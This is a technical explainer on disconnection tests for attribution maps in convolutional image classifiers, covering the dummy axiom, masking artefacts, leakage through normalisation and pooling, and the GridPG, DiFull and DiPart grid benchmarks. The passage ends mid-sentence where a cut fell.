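# Disconnection tests for attribution methods: checking whether an explanation highlights inputs that could not have affected the output

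## What is an attribution map, and how can a disconnected region show that it is wrong?

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input and one of the model's outputs, and scores each part of the input for how much it contributed to the output. This set of scores is called an attribution map. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and people view the scores as a heat map over the image. Developers use attribution maps to find faults in a model, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

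Sarpong and Commey (2026) mention dozens of methods from the last decade for computing the scores in their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and note that two methods applied to the same prediction frequently disagree about which features mattered most. There is usually no known correct answer to compare them against, but a disconnection test provides part of one. The experimenter cuts a region of the input off from the output, so that nothing in the region can change the output, and then checks whether the map still gives the region credit, which would mean the map is wrong there.

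### From pixels to a logit

Suppose a convolutional network correctly classifies a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf. The network starts from a grid of numbers, three per pixel for colour. Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, commonly three pixels by three. Each filter slides over the image, and at each position the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Most networks then replace negative totals with zero, a step called ReLU. The results from all positions form a new grid, called the filter's feature map. A filter that responds to edges between dark and light has high values in its feature map along the outline of the wings and values close to zero on a smooth patch of leaf.

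The second layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the first, the third to those of the second, and so on. Each unit therefore depends on a wider patch of the image, called its receptive field, than the units in the layer below. With 3 × 3 filters moving one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second, and 7 × 7 in the third. Most networks also shrink the grid from layer to layer, which makes receptive fields grow faster. An image 224 pixels across may end as a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each sitting over a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. The receptive field of a cell in a late layer is usually much larger than the patch beneath it.

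The classification head turns the last feature maps into logits, one raw score per class. In the common design it first averages each feature map over all positions (global average pooling) and then takes a weighted sum. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of the $k$-th feature map at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant that the network has learned for class $c$. The logit is

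$$f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), whose tests on image grids supply much of the evidence on this subject, describes the head in the reverse order, as scoring every position separately and then averaging the scores. Either way, a corner of the leaf counts as much in the average as the middle of a wing.

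A final step, softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and it matters whether a map explains the logit or the probability. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability, because it raises the logits of rival classes more. Likewise, a region that is not connected to the butterfly's logit could still change the butterfly's probability by changing the logits of other classes. "Disconnected" therefore always means disconnected from a particular output, which for classifiers is normally a logit.

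### How the methods compute their scores

Rao and colleagues group attribution methods by how they work. Some send a signal backwards from the output to the input, some weight the activations of a late layer, and some alter the input and measure how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do not belong to any single group.

The simplest backward signal is the gradient, the rate at which the logit $f$ changes when pixel $i$ changes a little:

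$$\text{Gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Input×Gradient}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Input×Gradient extends a practice from linear models, where the product of a coefficient and a feature's value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Deep networks are not linear, so the product of gradient and input can misstate a feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Input×Gradient is also zero, even though $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

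Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, measures the input against a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, for instance a black image. It collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, Integrated Gradients scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

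Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a late layer by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and stretches the result to the size of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, and so on down to the pixels, with rules meant to keep the total constant. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time with a neutral value and records how far the logit falls. RISE hides random parts of the image over many trials and scores each pixel by the outputs from the trials in which it stayed visible. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, score each pixel by its average marginal contribution to the output over all the orders in which the pixels could be added.

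### Looking right and being right

A map is faithful if it agrees with what the model computed, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. People easily confuse the two, because someone who sees a map with a bright butterfly on a dark leaf naturally concludes that both the network and the map are working correctly. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still judge maps for segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, almost always by visual plausibility.

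*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) suggests that a tidy map, which most people would prefer, can leave out context the network uses. The paper compares Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on a sign-language classifier. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted closely around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and extended somewhat beyond it. When the network saw only the region that Grad-CAM++ had highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.40% on average. The paper concludes that the network had been using context outside that region. This is likely but not certain, because the network could also have lost confidence simply because it had never seen pictures with everything but the fingers blanked out.

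Many evaluations compare attribution maps with outlines drawn by people, but an outline records where the object is and doesn't show which pixels affected the logit. *Extremal Contours* (2025), for instance, reports the share of positive attribution that falls inside a human-drawn box or mask, though it describes this as alignment with human labels and rightly measures faithfulness separately. Sundararajan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients gave credit to pixels on the leaf as well as on the butterfly. An outline of the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, but cabbage butterflies sit on leaves, and a network trained on photographs of them may well have learned to use the leaf. If the network did rely on the leaf, a map confined to the wings would be wrong but still get a perfect score.

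Cai and colleagues call this a paradox. Grading an explanation requires precise knowledge of the model's behaviour, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Removal experiments like the one with the sign-language classifier are the usual compromise, but they have the weakness just mentioned. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the experimental evaluations they could think of and concluded that none could distinguish between artefacts of altering the image, problems with the model and problems with the attribution method. They therefore turned to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

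### An input that does nothing

One of these axioms, the basis of every disconnection test, requires the attribution to a variable to be zero if the function that the network computes does not depend on that variable. Sundararajan and colleagues call this Sensitivity(b). Its older name, dummy, comes from the economic problem of sharing a project's cost among participants with different demands, where a participant whose demand does not affect the cost pays nothing.

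The axiom is now standard, under several names. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it as Dummy. Sarpong and Commey give one version for networks, called Sensitivity(b), and one for games, in which a null player must receive nothing because its arrival never changes the worth of any coalition. The two versions can differ because whether a pixel that the network ignores is also a null player depends on how the game defines a missing pixel. This causes problems for some Shapley values.

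How strong must "does not depend" be? Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish three grades of irrelevance. A feature is globally null for $f$ if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are:

$$\sup_{\,x,\,x' \text{ equal except in feature } j} |f(x) - f(x')| = 0.$$

An input feature is globally null if the output never depends on it, locally null at a given input if the output doesn't depend on it anywhere in some neighbourhood of that input, and pointwise null if the gradient with respect to it is zero at that input. For well-behaved functions, global nullity implies local nullity, and local nullity implies pointwise nullity. The converses fail. For example, in $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, $x$ is locally null at $x = 2$ but not globally null, because the output changes with $x$ when $x < 1$.

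A test has to use the global grade of irrelevance, where a feature cannot affect the output at any input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, state as an axiom that if replacing feature $j$ by any value leaves the output unchanged at every input, then feature $j$ gets zero at every input. They report that naive attempts at a local version lead to contradictions. The one-variable function shows how one can arise. At $x = 2$ a local axiom would require a score of 0, while completeness with baseline 0 requires a score of 1, and there is no other feature to receive that score. A method that looks beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input may therefore credit a pixel with zero gradient, but it is wrong if it credits a pixel that could not affect the output at any input.

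Sundararajan and colleagues could not tell whether a bad result came from an artefact of removing pixels, unexpected behaviour by the model, or a fault in the attribution method. This strict form of the condition rules out the first two causes, because the experimenter removes no pixels and the model cannot use the region at all. Any credit given to the region must therefore be an error of the attribution method. Rao and colleagues accordingly divide credit into possible and impossible attributions, and the construction gives a definite answer only about the impossible ones.

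The test's verdict also does not depend on choices, such as the baseline, that otherwise make attributions hard to compare. Sarpong and Commey work through the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Neither attribution is wrong, because each explains the change from a different baseline. People can disagree about how to split credit between features that interact, but there is little room to dispute that a feature the function ignores should get none. If we add such a feature as a third input, its partial derivative is zero everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives it zero under any baseline. Gradient and Input×Gradient give it zero for the same reason.

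If a map puts a third of its credit on a disconnected region, it is unfaithful, and we can tell this without a theory of how networks recognise butterflies. Finding no credit in that region proves far less. A map made entirely of zeros would pass the test. So would the plain gradient of $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ with an ignored input added, because it gives zero both to the ignored input and to the input responsible for the entire output. A disconnected region can't reveal that second error, for which Sundararajan and colleagues have a companion axiom, Sensitivity(a). It requires a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and their predictions differ.

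Sarpong and Commey's survey includes a table of which attribution methods satisfy the dummy axiom, also called Sensitivity(b). It lists Gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley family as satisfying the axiom unconditionally, and Grad-CAM, relevance propagation, Occlusion and RISE as satisfying it only under certain conditions. Guided backpropagation, which changes how the backward signal passes through ReLU units, does not satisfy it in general. These entries are the survey's interpretation of each method in its canonical form, and the Shapley entry takes the definition of the game as given. The table gives good reason to suspect some methods, but it doesn't show how much credit a conditional method misplaces on a real network, which could be a trace or most of the map.

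Not everyone accepts the dummy axiom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity, along with some smoothness conditions, must agree with a form of Input×Gradient up to an error that depends on how curved the function is. They consider this too restrictive and keep only linearity. In their simplest two-feature construction, the score of feature 2 is the average of $f$ over all values of feature 1, with feature 2 held at its actual value. If $f$ ignores feature 2, that average is the model's mean output, which is generally not zero, so even a carefully derived method can break the dummy axiom. The violation is minor, because the ignored feature gets the same score whatever its value, and subtracting the mean output would bring that score to zero. Besides, anyone who takes a bright patch on a heat map to mean "this part mattered" is already assuming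 the dummy axiom.

An ordinary image classifier has no disconnected region to use for this test. Global average pooling makes every position in the last feature maps contribute to the logit, and the receptive fields of those positions together cover the whole image. A region may have no effect on the output for one photograph but a large effect for the next. To guarantee that a region cannot affect the output, the tester has to build the disconnection into the network.

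## What does it take to stop part of an input from influencing the output?

Divide an input into two parts: the region under test, with content $r$, and everything else, with content $s$. The region is disconnected from an output $f$ if

$$f(s, r) = f(s, r') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and for all contents } r, r' \text{ of the region.}$$

This is the global nullity of Raskutti and colleagues, applied to a block of pixels instead of a single feature. Two weaker conditions look similar, but a region that influences the output can satisfy either of them. One is their pointwise version, which requires only a zero gradient at a particular input. The other is that the output stays the same when the tester replaces the region with one chosen baseline, such as black.

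A function of two pixels shows the difference. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let

$$f(s, r) = 2s + 3\,\text{ReLU}(1 - r).$$

If both pixels are white, the output is 2 + 3·ReLU(0) = 2. This point lies on the corner of the ReLU, where standard software sets the slope to zero. The software therefore reports a zero gradient for $r$, although darkening $r$ even slightly would raise the output. The baseline condition can also miss an influence. If $4r(1-r)$ replaces the second term, the output is the same for a white $r$ and a black one, but a mid-grey $r$ raises it by 1.

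### Painting and cutting

In the first function, painting $r$ black raises the output from 2 to 5, because the weight of 3 is still there and the black pixel now activates it. Because $r$ still affects the output, an attribution map that assigns attribution to $r$ would be correct. For example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of black for $s$ and white for $r$ gives 2 to $s$ and 3 to $r$. A tester who assumed that $r$ was disconnected because it was black would count those 3 units as an error.

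Setting the weight of 3 to zero leaves $f = 2s$. The output is then 2 for every $r$, so any credit given to $r$ is wrong. This cut changes the function and leaves the input alone, whereas painting does the reverse. After a cut, the region can contain anything, including a second butterfly to test whether a method simply highlights butterflies.

In an intermediate case, a tester could make the painting part of the network by adding a first layer that multiplies $r$ by zero. The output is then 5 whatever $r$ is, so the original pixel is formally disconnected. In an image classifier, though, the later layers would still receive a black patch and respond to it. Grad-CAM scores positions in a late layer, and the positions over the patch would still influence the logit. Testing such a method requires cutting the network between the layer it scores and the logit, and also stopping the pixels from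 reaching the positions that remain connected to the logit.

### How networks respond to a painted region

Trained networks respond to painted regions much as the two-pixel function does. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, and classified the results with ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. With half of the patches blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares scattered over it resembled.

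They call this missingness bias. Filling the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but a blurred patch still shows roughly what was in it. ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the least important patches were removed first. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patches were ranked using a gradient map of a ResNet-50, and whether such maps can be trusted is the question being tested. The drift in predictions towards mazes and crosswords, however, doesn't depend on any ranking.

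If an attribution map for the crossword logit highlights the black squares in the flatworm picture, it is probably right. Painting therefore can't provide the ground truth that a disconnection test needs.

The outline and position of a mask can also carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied removal experiments, in which the tester deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest, retrains the classifier and measures how far its accuracy falls. They trained a network on the masks alone, which were black-and-white images showing only which pixels an attribution method had picked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full images. Their simplest illustration is a task where the object is either on the left or on the right. If a good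 map highlights the object and the tester deletes it, the position of the hole still reveals the answer.

They make this precise with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after the tester has filled in the deleted pixels. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

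The left side limits how well a retrained classifier can do. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the experiment is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the class information the mask would add to the filled-in image. If the tester fills every hole with the same colour, the mask is easy to recover from the image, so the third term falls to about zero and the second counts in full. A small network with three convolutional layers could identify the filled-in pixels with almost no errors. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) makes the same objection to removal tests.

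This kind of leakage occurs only when the mask varies with the class. If a black block covers the bottom third of every picture, $I(C;M)$ is zero. Fixing the block's position therefore prevents the leakage, but the block can still raise or lower every logit, just as painting $r$ raised the output from 2 to 5.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of a mask's outline from the effect of its colour. They covered the object in each photograph with a mask of exactly its shape. Then they cut the mask into four pieces and moved each piece to the opposite corner, which kept the area and colour but destroyed the outline. The broken mask uncovers part of the object, so the change in accuracy for any one masking technique mixes the effect of the outline with that of the newly visible content. Comparing the changes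 across techniques is still informative because the uncovered content is the same for each. By that comparison, ResNet-50 relied on the outline more under black or grey paint than under layer masking, a technique they introduced. For sunglasses and obelisks, black or grey paint in the shape of the object reduced accuracy much less than layer masking did, presumably because the painted shape still looked like the object. Colour also misled the network, which often classified prairie grouse under black masks as black grouse.

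In another of their experiments, the arrangement of the removed patches affected accuracy more than their importance did. Averaged from no patches removed to all removed, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.34 when the most salient patches went first and 0.18 when black patches appeared in random order. Salient patches tend to be close together, while randomly placed ones form a maze-like pattern.

Retraining the network or filling the missing pixels more carefully helps, up to a point. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out, its predictions became far more stable, but it was no longer the network they had set out to examine. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a network trained with grey patches coped well with grey but still seemed to use the outline for classes such as sunglasses. Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of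 its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the filled pixels much harder to spot. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most relevant pixels first and once by deleting the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling.

That helps removal experiments but not disconnection tests, because the network still processes the filled region and may use it. Replacing part of the input with a chosen baseline also remains ordinary practice for inputs other than images. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing a word with a special mask token as common.

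### Where to cut a convolutional network

The classification head is the easiest place to cut. Instead of averaging each feature map over all positions, the tester averages over a chosen set $V$:

$$f_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(i,j)\in V} A^k_{ij}.$$

Positions outside $V$ no longer enter the sum. Some networks instead have a dense layer here, in which every unit has a weight for every position. In that case, the tester sets the weights from positions outside $V$ to zero. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) did this in a version of VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, and kept those weights at zero throughout training.

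Either cut disconnects positions in the last feature maps, but not all the pixels beneath them, because the receptive fields of the remaining positions include some of those pixels. For example, Taimeskhanov and colleagues zeroed the weights from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the VGG network's last feature maps. Those nine rows lie over 144 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, were disconnected.

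The figure of 54 follows from the architecture. Thirteen layers of 3 × 3 filters and four pooling steps give each cell in the last grid a receptive field 196 pixels across. The fifth row of cells, the lowest one still connected, is centred 72 pixels from the top of the image, so it depends on pixels down to 72 + 98 = 170. Only the 54 rows below that are disconnected. A tester who assumed that everything under the zeroed cells was disconnected would be wrong about 90 rows of pixels.

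In general, a region of pixels is disconnected only if it lies outside the receptive field of every position that still reaches the logit. In deep networks, there is often no such region. In ResNet-152, which Rao and colleagues used in their tests, the receptive field of a cell in the last grid is more than 1,400 pixels across, so cutting connections only in the head disconnects no pixels in an image of ordinary size. Distant pixels may have very little influence, but they count as disconnected only if they have none.

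Rao and colleagues stop one region of an image from influencing another region's output by passing each cell of an image grid through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own head, a construction they call DiFull. They point out that this is equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever the filter overlaps a neighbouring cell. They contrast it with removing pixels, since a patch of baseline values may still affect the decision through its shape and location. An advantage of separate passes over zeroing weights in a dense layer is that the network doesn't need retraining, because each pass handles a single image of the kind it was trained on.

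A third approach, layer masking, adjusts every layer. Before each convolution, Balasubramanian and Feizi multiply the masked positions by zero, then fill a narrow rim with averages of the visible neighbours so that the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. With half of the 16 × 16 patches removed this way, ResNet-50 still classified over 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly without retraining.

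For a given mask, the method stops the hidden pixels from affecting the output. But it treats a position in the next layer as visible if any of its inputs were visible, so the visible area grows with each layer of 3 × 3 filters. After enough layers, positions directly over the hidden pixels carry information from elsewhere and contribute to the logit. If Grad-CAM highlights those positions, its map correctly shows which parts of the late layer mattered. The error comes when someone stretches the map over the image and concludes that the hidden pixels mattered. A disconnection test for a method like Grad-CAM should therefore disconnect both the pixels and the positions over them from the output, as separate passes with separate heads do.

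### How influence leaks back

Calculating receptive fields from filter sizes works only if filters and local pooling are the only operations that combine different positions, but many networks have other operations that do this.

Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, for example, average each feature map over all positions, calculate a scaling factor for each map from these averages, and multiply the whole map by its factor. This immediately expands the receptive field to the entire image. Suppose a feature map has the values 1 and 1 in the part that should stay connected and 3 and 3 in the part that should be disconnected. The average is 2. If new content changes the last two values to 5 and 5, the average becomes 3, which can change the scaling factors and therefore the first two values, even though no filter crossed the boundary. Balasubramanian and Feizi's masked version of the average sets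 the hidden values to zero and divides by the average of the mask, which is 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. Here that gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, whatever the hidden region contains.

Normalisation can leak in the same way. Layer normalisation, as Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) write it in *LibraGrad*, subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation:

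$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from $x$ itself and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the average runs over positions, the region affects every output. Take 0 and 2 as the visible values and 0 and 2 again as the values in the region. The mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the visible values become −1 and 1. If the region's values change to 2 and 4, the mean becomes 2 and the standard deviation about 1.4, and the same visible values become about −1.4 and 0. Some networks normalise across the feature maps at each position separately, and this does not carry anything from one position to another. The name of the layer is therefore not enough to tell whether it leaks, and the tester has to look at what the average covers.

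Batch normalisation is the layer that causes most confusion, because it behaves differently during training and afterwards. During training it takes the mean and variance of each feature map over all positions of all images in the current batch, which mixes everything. Once training is over, it normally uses a stored mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which are the same for every input. The operation is then

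$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}\right),$$

with learned constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Mehri and colleagues list it among the affine transformations, meaning multiplication by fixed weights and addition of a fixed constant. The value at each position depends only on the input at that position, so nothing in the region can leak through it.

This is safe only if the software is in evaluation mode. In PyTorch, a common programming library, a new network starts in training mode and stays there until the programmer switches it. If a tester forgets to switch it and sends four grid cells through the network as one batch, the shared mean and variance reconnect the cells, even though each cell has its own pass. Preprocessing can also reconnect parts of the input before the network receives it. If a program rescales each picture by its own average brightness,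 the region influences every pixel.

### Checking the cut

These leaks are easy to overlook in the code but usually easy to detect in the output. Before running any attribution method, the tester should hold $s$ fixed, fill the region with many different contents $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and calculate

$$\max_{i,j}\,|f(s, r_i) - f(s, r_j)|.$$

This should be zero, apart from rounding, for several choices of $s$. In the two-pixel example with $s = 1$, filling $r$ with 0, ¼, ½ and 1 gives outputs of 5, 4.25, 3.5 and 2 while the weight is in place, and 2 every time after it is removed. Testers should record the logit rather than the probability.

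Random noise alone is a poor choice of fill because two large patches from the same distribution have almost the same average and spread, so a leak through pooling or normalisation would be hard to detect. The fills should differ in brightness and contrast and include plain black and white, photographs of other classes and of the class whose logit is under test, and some values well outside the normal range. They should also extend to the edge of the region, where overlapping receptive fields have the most influence.

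A small difference in the logit can come from rounding error rather than a leak. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the tester should first run an identical input several times to see how much the logit varies. If the difference is larger than this variation, repeating the calculation at higher numerical precision can help to identify the cause, because it shrinks rounding errors but not a real leak. If the leak comes from overlapping receptive fields, the tester can move the boundary inwards until the logit stops changing, and use only the smaller region for the test.

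If an attribution method scores a late layer, the tester also has to check that layer by replacing the activations at the supposedly disconnected positions and confirming that the logit stays the same. Otherwise, layer masking would pass the check on its pixels even though the corresponding positions in the late layer still influenced the output.

Testing many fills can't prove that a region is disconnected, because the definition covers every possible content and some unit might respond only to a pattern the tester never tried. The proof comes from tracing every operation in the construction that could carry a value from the region to the logit, and the fills help catch mistakes in the tracing or the code. The tester should also change $s$ and confirm that the logit changes, because a broken network that always returns the same number would pass every other part of the check.

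## How does the grid disconnection test work, and which methods fail it?

Rao and colleagues developed their disconnection test from an older test on image grids, in which nothing is disconnected. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) used the older test in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* to compare attribution maps from standard methods with those that their new type of network produces itself. They put pictures of different classes together in a grid, computed an attribution map for each class, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the picture of that class. Later papers call this the Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG.

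Write $A^+(p)$ for the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero. In a grid of $n \times n$ pictures, the localisation score for cell $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2}\,\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{cell } j} A^+(p)}.$$

Suppose the top-left cell of a 2 × 2 grid shows a butterfly, and the map for the butterfly's logit gives 6 units of positive attribution to that cell and 2, 1 and 1 to the others. The score is 6/10 = 0.6, and the ideal score is 1. A map that spreads attribution evenly over an $n \times n$ grid gets $1/n^2$, which is 0.25 here and about 0.11 on the 3 × 3 grids that Böhle and colleagues used.

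If a map is scored against a hand-drawn outline of a butterfly, it is penalised for crediting the leaf underneath, even if the network used the leaf. In a grid, the leaf and the butterfly are in the same cell, so crediting the leaf doesn't lower the score. But the score is only informative if the network can recognise each picture on its own. If no cell gives the network much evidence for any class, even a faithful map will score close to chance. Böhle and colleagues therefore used only the pictures that the network classified most confidently.

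### A lookalike in another cell

GridPG assumes that only the butterfly's cell contains evidence for the butterfly. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail, using a grid with two different kinds of dog at opposite corners. The network classifies each dog correctly when given its picture alone. But the dogs share low-level features, and in the grid the dog at the bottom right influences the logit for the dog at the top left. Occlusion assigns attribution to both dogs. GridPG counts the attribution to the second dog as an error, although it may well be correct.

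The error can make a wrong map score higher than a correct one. Suppose that, in a network with global average pooling, the evidence for the first kind of dog averages 8 over the positions in the top-left cell, 2 over those in the bottom-right cell and 0 in the other two. Leaving out the constant, the logit is (8 + 2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2.5, and a fifth of it comes from the second dog. A correct map would score 0.8, while a map with all its attribution on the first dog would score 1.

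Using confidently classified pictures makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because confidence depends on the differences between logits. If the network gives a picture's own class a logit of 12 and a similar class a logit of 7, and the other classes are negligible, it is more than 99% confident. The picture could still add substantially to the similar class's logit when it shares a grid with a picture of that class.

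A low GridPG score can therefore come from an inaccurate map or from an accurate map of a network that used the wrong cell. When Rao and colleagues looked at the worst-scoring maps from Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, they found that many of them highlighted features in other cells that fitted the target class and that the network might have used. They could not tell from GridPG alone which maps were inaccurate.

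### Cutting the cells apart

DiFull removes every path from one cell to another cell's logit. Each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately, so no filter covers parts of two pictures. The resulting feature maps then go back to their places in the grid. A single classification head would normally average over the whole grid, but DiFull gives each cell its own head, with the same trained weights, that averages only over the positions in that cell. The tester picks a cell, takes its head's logit for the class of its picture, and uses the attribution method to compute a map of the whole grid for that logit.

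If $x_1$ is the picture at the top left and $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are the others, the function that the method has to explain is

$$f_c(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = g_c(x_1),$$

where $g_c$ is the logit that the ordinary network gives to class $c$ for a single picture. The other three pictures do not appear on the right-hand side, so they are disconnected in the strict sense. A score of 1 is now a requirement for a faithful map, and 1 − $L$ is the share of positive attribution that is impossible. In the example with scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1, a tester using DiFull would know that 40% of the positive credit was wrong.

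DiFull takes no more computation than GridPG. Four small pictures have as many pixels as one 2 × 2 grid, so the convolutional layers do the same amount of work, and the heads do less. If a head reads a 7 × 7 block of the last feature maps, GridPG applies it to 64 overlapping blocks of the grid, while DiFull applies it four times.

### Why one class appears twice

In GridPG, every picture in a grid has a different class. In DiFull, the top-left and bottom-right cells show different pictures of the same class, and the other two cells show other classes. Rao and colleagues repeat the class to test whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class, even if the network didn't use it.

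Without a repeated class in the grid, a method that highlights butterflies wherever they are could do well by accident. If the only butterfly is in the connected cell, the method's map will look faithful. Adding a second butterfly in a disconnected cell exposes the problem, and the method scores 0.5 if it divides its attribution equally between the two.

Repeating a class in a DiFull grid does not change the correct attribution, because the second butterfly has no influence on the first one's logit. In GridPG, both butterflies would raise the logit, so a faithful map would have to highlight both.

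### DiPart

DiFull tests a rather artificial network, since ordinary classifiers don't process the four quarters of an image separately. Rao and colleagues therefore added an intermediate test, DiPart, which keeps the separate heads but passes the whole grid through the convolutional layers at once. Each head still averages only over the positions that correspond to its own cell, but the receptive fields of those positions extend into neighbouring cells.

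At the last convolutional layer, DiPart disconnects the other cells just as DiFull does, because the average excludes their positions. The disconnection is only partial at the pixel level, since a pixel just across the boundary can affect the logit, and an attribution map that assigns it importance may be correct. In a very deep network such as ResNet-152, the receptive field is wider than the grid, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that any pixel is disconnected.

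DiFull and DiPart gave similar results for every method. They differed most for the gradient methods and Layer-CAM, whose DiPart scores fell somewhat towards the input, where receptive fields overlap most. Even there, the extra credit formed a narrow band around the target cell that was hard to see in the maps. This suggests that the results don't depend on DiFull's artificial setup, although only DiFull makes it certain which pixels could not have affected the output.

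### The experiments

In 2022, Rao and colleagues tested two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The extended version of their study added VGG19, ResNet-152, ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet. All seven are convolutional networks, and the newest design dates from 2017.

The grids contain only validation images that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. For GridPG, this reduces the lookalike problem. DiFull doesn't need the threshold for its ground truth, since a disconnected cell can't affect the output, whatever it shows. The threshold still helps by providing clear evidence in the connected cell for a method to find.

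The researchers computed 2,000 maps on 2 × 2 grids for each method in each of the three tests. GridPG needs 500 grids because each of the four cells serves as the target once. DiFull and DiPart need 1,000 because only the two cells with the repeated class serve as targets. The researchers repeated the tests on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with a shortened VGG11. The patterns were similar, with generally lower scores on 3 × 3 grids, which have more wrong cells that a method could credit.

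The twelve methods include most of those introduced earlier, such as Gradient, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and RISE. They also include four variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses a different formula to calculate the feature maps' weights from gradients, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM estimate the weights from each map's effect on the class score, and Layer-CAM gives every position in a feature map its own weight.

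These methods normally score different things. Gradient methods score pixels and have to explain the whole network, while Grad-CAM scores positions in the last convolutional layer and has to explain only the classification head, which is much easier. A raw comparison between them partly measures the difficulty of the task. Rao and colleagues therefore split the network $f$ into two parts at a chosen layer:

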